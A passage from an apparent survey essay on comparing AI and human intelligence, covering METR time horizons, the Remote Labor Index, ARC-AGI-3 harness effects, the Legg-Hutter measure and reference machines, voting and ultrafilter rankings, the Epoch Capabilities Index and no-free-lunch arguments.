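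Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

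METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. In May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, mentions one model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few long tasks, and METR had to guess how long humans would take on many of them. The estimates also depend on the statistical model, and some recent horizons fell by up to 20% when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in it.

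The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that an error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that affect all tasks alike would have this effect. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, for example, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, the growth rate could also be wrong, and the reanalysis lacked the data to check this.

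An hour of human working time also doesn't represent a constant amount of difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to work out how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, ability is not necessarily improving steadily.

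A model with a long 50% horizon isn't necessarily reliable. If a model had a horizon of 27 hours and *k* were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

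Repeated attempts help less than the 50% figure suggests. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed tasks, the figure is only 62.5%. Someone would still have to recognise which attempt had worked.

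The specialists fail at some of the tasks too, so the horizon is not the point at which a machine equals a person. On a task where half of the specialists give up, a model that succeeds half the time does no worse than they do.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the result as a whole, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all the tasks people are paid to do. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical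 arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on such hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon in software doesn't show how well models do these tasks now.

### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including design, animation, architecture and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, with 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects where the judges say yes.

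The human standard for each project is therefore one particular professional, with the tools and time the job allowed. The resources are working hours and money. The freelancers took 29 hours on average, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 projects. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score of 41% by six points either way, but it couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points.

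The best agent still falls below the professional standard on nearly three projects in five. Its score of 41% should be compared with the score a second freelancer would get, which would also be below 100% because the second freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project. The 41% therefore doesn't mean that the agent has 41% of a professional's ability.

Whether such an agent is useful depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, while running the agent and checking its work costs $40. A client who tries the agent first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails pays $235 on average at a success rate of 2.5%, more than hiring the freelancer from the start. At a success rate of 41.3%, the average falls to about $157. The client breaks even at 20%, so in this invented case the agent became worth using while still failing at most projects. The threshold is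 much higher if the client can't tell good work from bad or if a late delivery is disastrous.

The index also can't be read as the share of jobs that machines could take over. It counts a small logo and a large architectural model equally, and it leaves out work that depends on talking to the client as the project develops. The agent starts with a finished brief, so it isn't tested on finding out what the customer wants, which an employee may have to do.

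Still, it is a useful check on the time horizon. If a horizon of 27 hours applied to these projects, the best agents should succeed on well over half of them, since most took people less than 12 hours. The actual rate was 41%, which fits METR's warning that hours of software work don't convert directly into hours of other work.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Both of these tests measure what a system can do now, however it came to be able to do it. Chollet thinks that this misses the point. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that anyone can buy skill at a given task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, so intelligence should be the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to

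learning efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test differ from those in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. By this measure, a chess master who needed one year of practice has learned more efficiently than one who needed ten, unless the faster learner already knew a similar game. Chollet then takes a weighted average over a stated range of tasks, so his definition needs a list of tasks as much as any other definition does.

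Chollet expresses the quantities through the lengths of the shortest computer programs that solve the task. No general procedure can find those lengths, so nobody can calculate the formula for a person or a machine, but it can guide the design of a test. The ARC-AGI series, which he started, is an attempt to build such a test. It requires little prior knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting, and it uses puzzles that the solver should not have seen before. The first two versions showed solvers a few worked examples, while the third, from March 2026, consists of games.

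Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe games in which an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules, the goal or what the colours represent, so the agent has to find out by acting. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Actions are the resource being measured, as a rough proxy for experience.

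ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve all the environments. This means that each environment is within human reach, not that any one person would finish them all. The best machine score that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, had confirmed was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by December under the foundation's standard conditions.

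Those conditions matter a great deal. A model needs a harness, the software that passes it the observations, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. The same models score very differently in a basic harness and in a fuller one:

| Model | Basic harness | Fuller harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
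| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra was also tested in a fuller harness that preserved its internal reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the fuller harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard one. News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% in the fuller harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. Much of the apparent improvement came from the change in harness.

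The standard harness is the right choice for comparing different companies' models, because it tests them all in the same way. For comparing models with people, the harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer, because human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next and don't have to rely on notes alone.

Other harnesses add more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and plan with it. NVIDIA (2026) likewise credits Claude Opus 5's rise from 30% to 100% to the whole agent system, not just the model. In Chollet's terms, a method that people worked out in advance is a prior. Zeng and colleagues also used a second model to rerun the games on which the first scored below 80 and kept the better score, whereas the human baseline comes from people playing a game for the first time.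 Their result shows what a well-designed system of models can do, but it is weaker evidence about how efficiently any one of them learns.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels, so leading models can now learn games of this kind from as little interaction as people do. This was far from true a few months earlier. The comparison counts only actions. It leaves out computing, which cost $18,817 for Astra's nearly perfect run, and whatever the model and the people had learned before the first game. The score also stops at 100%, so it can't show how far a machine is ahead.

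ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. It says it aims to measure the gap between current AI and that standard. A low score on a fair test shows that there is a gap, but a system with a perfect score may still fall short in ways the test doesn't measure. The foundation is working on a fourth version of its test for early 2027, which will measure whether systems can come up with new ideas.

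### Are results the wrong thing to compare?

Richardson and colleagues object to all comparisons of this kind. They hold that intelligence is the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that process. A student who copies an essay, for example, hands in the trace without having gone through the process. Language models learn from enormous numbers of such traces, which rarely include abandoned drafts.

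Richardson and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a machine can be equivalent to a person. Weak equivalence means that the two produce the same outputs. Hard equivalence means that they also use the same step-by-step procedure on the same basic architecture, which is too strict a standard for comparing a computer with a brain. Strong equivalence, the standard they propose, falls between these and requires both to show the same seven features of process, though each may do so in its own way. The solver tries things and revises them, returns to the work over time, tolerates uncertainty, responds to the material, judges which problems are worth solving, answers to others, and changes through practice. These features are not exclusively human. For example, a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site sends out scouts, compares their findings, and commits only as evidence builds up.

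They assessed nine kinds of AI system against this list and found that most carry out trial and revision, and several respond to results from their tools, but none decides for itself what the problem is. They propose "process audits" that would give people and machines the same probes. One probe is a question that lacks the information needed to answer it, such as when a train will arrive if it leaves at noon. A solver who points out what is missing scores better than one who confidently says three o'clock. Another probe gives the solver a related problem in a later session, without any record of the first, to see whether the earlier attempt left a lasting improvement.

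There is some evidence that people and AI agents work through tasks differently. Richardson and colleagues cite a study by Rmus and colleagues, who gave both groups 30 cognitive tasks and could tell them apart by how they worked, even on tasks where they performed equally well. This difference does not establish a deficiency, since people also differ in method, as when one person multiplies with an abacus and another with a pencil.

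A language model called Centaur offers better support. Researchers trained it on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts what people will do in new experiments better than models designed for the purpose. Yet it often still matches people's original choices after testers remove the instructions or make them misleading, so it can't be relying on what the instructions mean. The original comparisons had hidden this important fault, but testers found it by changing the task and comparing outputs again, which suggests that broader tests may be enough to fix the problem with narrow ones.

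Some of the seven features also look more like facts about a solver's situation than about intelligence. AI agents get their objectives from people, but so did the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories after a brain injury doesn't change with practice in the way the list requires, yet may still reason well about the problem at hand. An audit can also rate a worse answer above a better one if the worse one came from a fuller process, so its ranking may be of little use to a patient who needs the correct diagnosis.

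Results are what count for users, as for the bank that a machine might break into, but nobody can test every situation in which a machine will act. Knowing how the machine gets its results could help predict how it will do in untested situations, just as knowing that a program adds by the written method, rather than by looking up answers in a table, helps predict whether it can add longer numbers. Richardson and colleagues have not yet run their audits. To help with such predictions, the audits would have to show that systems with higher process scores fail less often on unfamiliar tasks than systems with equally good results so far but lower process scores.

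## Can results on many tasks be combined into one measure?

When a person and a machine each do better on some tasks, the weight given to each task can determine which has the higher total. Suppose a person scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, while a machine scores 60 and 80. If the first task has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the person's total is 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) and the machine's is 60*w* + 80(1 − *w*). The person leads only if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, the machine leads by 70 to 65.

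Even equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the tester scales the scores. Suppose nobody scores below 50 on the first task, so the tester rescales it so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays the same. The person's 90 becomes 80 and the machine's 60 becomes 20. With equal weights, the person now wins by 60 to 50, although neither performed any differently.

### Counting every environment

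Legg and Hutter avoid choosing tasks by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They define an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum Σ runs over every environment μ in the set E. The agent's policy is π, and its score is Υ, the Greek capital upsilon. E contains all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

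The weight of an environment is therefore 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. The weight depends on complexity rather than difficulty, so a very complicated environment has a low weight even when it is easy, for example because it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter can't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. For example, the expected answer to the intelligence test question "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next number is 58. Test-takers get credit for choosing the simpler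 pattern, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference on average.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always lead to the best result. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays 20 ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn, handing over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note a sensible player says yes every time, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer. Their measure gives less weight to a game with a special rule for the thirteenth note, because it takes longer to describe than the same game without that rule.

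Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score on this measure because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. A basic program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher because it can make some progress in a vast number of environments. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

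Nobody can calculate the score exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Chollet's learning efficiency. A tester could estimate it from a sample of randomly generated environments, but would first have to choose which computer runs the programs.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure complexity on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If this machine had a built-in command for chess, chess would count as a very simple environment.

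Suppose the two tasks at the start of this section are the only environments, and that on one reference machine it takes 10 bits to describe the first and 12 to describe the second. The first task then has four times the weight of the second, or 80% of the total, and the person wins by 80 to 64. On another reference machine, where the first task takes 12 bits and the second takes 10, the weights are swapped and the machine being tested wins by 76 to 50.

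Any reference machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. But a translation program of 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

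*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how a badly chosen reference machine affects AIXI, the ideal agent in Hutter's theory. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It can't run on any real computer, but it gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

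AIXI fails in an environment where the first action it would choose brings no reward ever again, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one likes on some reference machine.

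AIXI can also perform badly because of its own reference machine, which sets the probabilities it starts with. With an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI assigns a very high probability to losing all future reward if it departs from some fixed policy, so it never departs from that policy and gets no evidence of the mistake. If the policy predicts only one binary digit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than a coin toss. A system that only makes predictions can recover from such a start because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

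Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make one natural. One idea is to allow only machines that can imitate an ordinary machine with a short extra program. But this would still allow a machine that makes AIXI stick to a fixed policy as long as AIXI expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward from it, because that machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The rule also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting machines by how easily they imitate one another, but no stable set of weights exists.

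The result means that the formula can't determine which choices of weights are reasonable, though some may still be more reasonable than others. Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates another across all computable environments, so a tester can't rank policies by dominance instead.

### Is a simpler environment more likely?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject using Occam's razor to weight environments, whichever machine is used to measure simplicity. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple and complex things exist together, as when elementary particles form planets and galaxies. They accept that simplicity is clearly useful in machine learning, where simpler hypotheses can be easier to compute and more reliable on new data, but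 that argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple.

A measure like Legg and Hutter's must give some preference to simplicity. Only finitely many environments have descriptions shorter than, say, 1,000 bits, while infinitely many have longer ones. If the weights add up to a finite total, extremely complex environments must get very little weight. That doesn't justify halving the weight with each bit, or counting noughts and crosses for more than medicine. Dominitz and Manski's objection is therefore strong for the environments people care about.

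They also discuss two rules that need no weights. Both are rules for choosing an action when the state of the world is unknown, but a tester could use them to rank agents. Maximin compares the worst results and prefers the agent whose worst result is better. Minimax regret looks at how far each agent falls short of the best result on each task, and prefers the agent whose largest shortfall is smaller. If the person improves from 40 to 55 on the second task, the two rules disagree:

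| Rule | Person (90 and 55) | Machine (60 and 80) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 72.5 | 70 | Person |
| Worst score | 55 | 60 | Machine |
| Largest shortfall | 25 | 30 | Person |

The ranking under minimax regret can also depend on who else takes the test. If a specialist joins and scores 0 on the first task and 100 on the second, the person's largest shortfall rises to 45 while the machine's stays at 30, so the machine moves ahead.

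Neither rule can distinguish between agents across all computable environments. Every agent's worst result is zero, because some environments never give any reward. The largest shortfall is also the same for every agent, at the maximum, because for each agent there is an environment that punishes the first action that agent takes and fully rewards any other first action. These rules therefore still need someone to choose a limited list of tasks.

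### Letting environments vote

Another way to avoid weights and scales is to treat each task as a voter that prefers whichever agent does better at it. The size of the lead no longer matters, which removes the problem of stretched scores. But majority voting can fail to produce a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Task | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 90 | 60 | 30 |
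| Diagnosis | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Scheduling | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The person beats Machine A at translation and scheduling. Machine A beats Machine B at translation and diagnosis. Machine B beats the person at diagnosis and scheduling. Each of the three loses to another by two tasks to one, so none of them is the overall winner.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem has no complete solution when there are three or more options and a finite number of voters. He wanted a rule that always produces a consistent ranking, respects any preference all voters share, and ranks two options without regard to the voters' opinions of a third. The only rules that meet these conditions make one voter a dictator, whose preferences always decide the result.

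*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) applies this to agents and environments, where a dictator would be a single environment that decides which of two agents is more intelligent. Alexander shows that this would be a bad measure because, for any agent and any single environment, another agent earns exactly the same reward there by following a fixed list of actions and ignoring everything it observes.

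Arrow's theorem doesn't hold for infinitely many voters, and there are infinitely many environments. Alexander therefore uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of environments count as winning blocs. It has four properties:

- the empty set never wins;
- a winning bloc still wins if more environments join it;
- the environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc;
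- for any set of environments, either that set wins or the rest do.

Alexander counts one agent as more intelligent than another if the environments where it does better form a winning bloc. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are winning blocs. It must be "free", meaning that no single environment is a winning bloc by itself, because otherwise that environment would decide every comparison.

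The third property prevents cycles. Suppose A beats B on one winning bloc and B beats C on another. A then beats C on every environment the two blocs share. The third property ensures that these shared environments also form a winning bloc, so A beats C overall. In the example with three tasks, this would make translation a winning bloc by itself, because it is the only task on which the person beats Machine A and Machine A beats Machine B. The other two tasks, on which Machine B beats the person, then could not form a winning bloc.

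With this method, any two agents are either equal or in a definite order, the order never forms a cycle, and adding a third agent doesn't change how the first two compare. Alexander also proves some general results. One is about a team of two agents that acts as one member if its first observation is an even number and as the other if it is odd. Replacing both members with more intelligent agents makes the team more intelligent.

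However, the method has strange consequences. Under any ultrafilter, such a team is exactly as intelligent as one of its members, because only the environments with even first observations or only those with odd ones determine the ranking. The team could therefore perform very badly in infinitely many environments without dropping in the ranking.

Nobody can use the method in practice, either. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but also that nobody can give a concrete example of one. Even if they could, results on any finite number of tasks, even a million, would not affect the ranking, because a finite set of environments never forms a winning bloc in a free ultrafilter. And if each of two agents does better in infinitely many environments, some free ultrafilters favour one agent and some favour the other, so the problem of choosing weights becomes one of choosing an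 ultrafilter. Alexander accepts that different choices may correspond to different kinds of intelligence. He also says the method isn't appropriate for humans, since it treats agents as unchanging.

### A general factor in test results

Psychologists have long derived the weights for combining test scores from the scores themselves. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and suggested that a general factor, which he called *g*, explained this. Factor analysis estimates such a factor from the correlations between scores, giving more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the others. Researchers don't have to choose the weights this way, but they still have to choose the tests and the people who take them.

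Researchers have found something similar in AI. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the results of 1,232 language models on a public leaderboard, and a smaller set of 88, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted the data better than one. AI benchmarks therefore have a good deal in common, but the number of factors depends on which models and tests a study includes.

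A strong common factor doesn't necessarily mean that the tests measure one ability. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary and running speed rise together, because older children know more words and have longer legs. Among language models, size and training can have the same effect as age. In a sample that ranges from tiny models to the largest, scores on nearly all tests will rise together, even if the tests measure largely unrelated abilities.

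### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single scale for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one. This also lets it compare old and new models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same numerical scale.

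Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, or ECI value. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

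Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. Epoch AI found that the highest value had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The ECI scale has no natural zero, so a model at 174 isn't 16% more capable than one at 150. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and translates it into expected benchmark scores. The puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. By the formula, a rise from 169 to 174 adds about four percentage points on WeirdML but less than half a point on ARC-AGI, where models at both levels should score above 99%.

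The index is useful for following progress and for estimating how a model will do on benchmarks it hasn't been tested on, but it is less useful for choosing a model for a particular job. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives values from before the release of Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. GPT-6 Astra's overall value later became 169, presumably because Epoch re-estimates the scale as new results arrive.

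A high place on the index doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong reports that Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Choosing tasks differently produces a different scale. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology. They chose the fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. The list suits someone who wants to know where expensive models will pay off, but a local council might need almost the opposite selection.

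### Do people and machines fit on one scale?

A factor found among AI models doesn't necessarily apply to people. Suppose four models score 15, 30, 45 and 60 on one test and 20, 40, 60 and 80, in the same order, on another. The two scores rise in proportion, so one number describes each model's results completely. A person who scores 90 and 40 would beat every model on the first test but only tie with the second-weakest model on the other, so no single position on the models' scale fits both results.

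The Epoch index has the same limitation. All its slopes are positive, so a higher value means a higher expected score on every benchmark. That is a reasonable approximation for models with similar strengths, but it can't describe the common case of a person who does better than a machine on one benchmark and worse on another. For example, most people solve nearly all the simple visual puzzles in the early ARC-AGI tests but do little better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions, while many models from 2024 did well on the science questions but poorly on the puzzles.

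The Epoch Capabilities Index rates benchmarks by how difficult they are for AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. A puzzle that most models fail is therefore rated as difficult even if every ten-year-old can solve it. If the ratings were based on people's results, the same puzzle would be among the easiest.

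A factor found among people has a similar gap, because it describes only how people differ and leaves out what they share. If every adult can recognise a friend's face and follow a simple conversation, tests of these abilities don't separate one adult from another, so they contribute nothing to *g*, however hard they are for a machine. Legg and Hutter add that a score relative to a group, like IQ, would work badly for machines, whose performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and changes as technology improves.

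Reporting several scales, such as one for abstract puzzles and one for scientific knowledge, is more informative than looking for a common factor in a combined sample of people and machines. The factor's weights would depend on how many people and how many models the sample contained, and the strongest factor might simply separate the two groups. Separate scales do not guarantee a complete ranking, since people may lead on one and machines on another.

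### Does intelligence belong to an agent at all?

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, such as its tools, surroundings and other agents. They therefore think that people who look for a single scale start out mistaken about what is intelligent.

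Barack and Jaegle compare an agent with one part of an electrical circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none can do it alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit. A man with Alzheimer's disease can find his way around Manhattan with directions in a notebook. Without the notebook, he can still reach a museum slowly, because the regular street grid limits where he can go. In a forest without his phone, he can only wander. They conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to the man, the notebook and the city together.

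They then ask who is more intelligent, Fred or George. Fred is a Stone Age toolmaker who has spent years learning to make the best axes of his time. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons that control a factory. George produces far better tools with less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test, but Fred would do better on a test of the skills his own world requires. Raising both in George's world wouldn't settle the question, because Fred's success depended partly on traits that suited his time, such as a willingness to obey a master for years.

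Barack and Jaegle infer that intelligence is "incommensurable" across agents, and that the idea of a truly general artificial intelligence is incoherent unless "general" is qualified. Taken literally, the first claim is too strong. If a chess program keeps beating Magnus Carlsen under the same rules and time limits, it is better at chess in those conditions. Both players depend on a context, but the context is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference in their results.

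Barack and Jaegle accept that one agent in its context can be more intelligent than another relative to a stated measure. By "incommensurable" they mean that any measure is relative to an agent and a context. Their view allows task-relative measures and rules out only a measure meant to hold for all tasks and conditions.

Some comparisons also hold across a wide range of contexts. A healthy adult does better than a newborn at almost any task, with or without a notebook, in a city or in a forest. The adult would score higher under almost any choice of weights. Comparisons therefore depend on context to different degrees, and a tester can measure how much by repeating the test with different tools and surroundings.

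Barack and Jaegle's boundary between an agent and its context is also hard to apply. They exclude anything needed for every type of task, so that oxygen doesn't count as part of an intelligent system. But someone who relies on a phone for navigation, shopping, work and conversation uses it for nearly everything too, so the same rule would exclude the phone as it became more important. They admit that their conditions won't settle every case.

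Their argument is strongest when a change of context reverses the result. A language model may draft a contract better than a lawyer when all the facts are in a file, but worse when someone has to get them from a nervous client. Anyone making an overall ranking would have to specify how often each situation occurs and how much it matters. The same is true of Fred and George, since Fred would do better at a stone workbench and George at a control panel.

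## Could any system outperform humans in every capability?

A machine that did better than Fred at the stone workbench and better than George at the control panel would rank above both of them, however much each setting counted. Defining superintelligence as superiority in every capability is appealing partly because it avoids the need to weight tasks. But the definition still requires a list of tasks, and no agent can be superior at every task on the longest possible list.

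### Every possible environment

Legg and Hutter's list contains every environment that a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter prove that on such a list every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true of a robot that never moves as well as one that makes the best possible use of all it observes.

The proof starts by assuming that a machine dominates a woman called Ruth. The two must act differently in some situation that both could reach, because otherwise they would always receive the same reward. Suppose both walk down the same corridor, and at the end Ruth turns left and the machine turns right. One of the computable environments contains this corridor and gives the maximum reward forever to anyone who turns left and no further reward to anyone who turns right. Ruth does better in that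 environment, which contradicts the assumption that the machine dominates her.

Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" because it rewards one policy and punishes its rival. It has a finite number of states and is easy to describe, since a program for it needs to store only the corridor and a single action, not everything Ruth would ever do. The result therefore still holds if someone removes all the more complicated environments from the list.

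Every buddy environment has a mirror image that looks the same up to the end of the corridor but rewards turning right, so an agent can't tell which of the two it is in, and any choice is wrong in one of them. Most tasks that people care about include clues to the right choice. A doctor choosing between two drugs can look at symptoms and test results, and the drug that works doesn't depend on who prescribes it. If the list contains only tasks with such clues, one agent can read them better than another on every task.

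### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a related result about search, the "no free lunch" theorem. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states it in this way: averaged over all possible problems on a given search space, any two search methods perform equally well, whatever the measure of performance. (The methods must not waste time by looking in the same place twice.)

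An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the boxes from left to right finds the first coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second try in two, on the third in one, and never in one. Opening them from right to left gives the same record, and so does choosing each box after seeing what was in the last. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a method that does particularly well on one set of problems must do correspondingly badly on all the others.

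But almost all possible problems have no pattern. Hutter has called the theorem a "myth" with little practical importance, because "we usually do not care about the maximum of white noise functions". In a white noise function, each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

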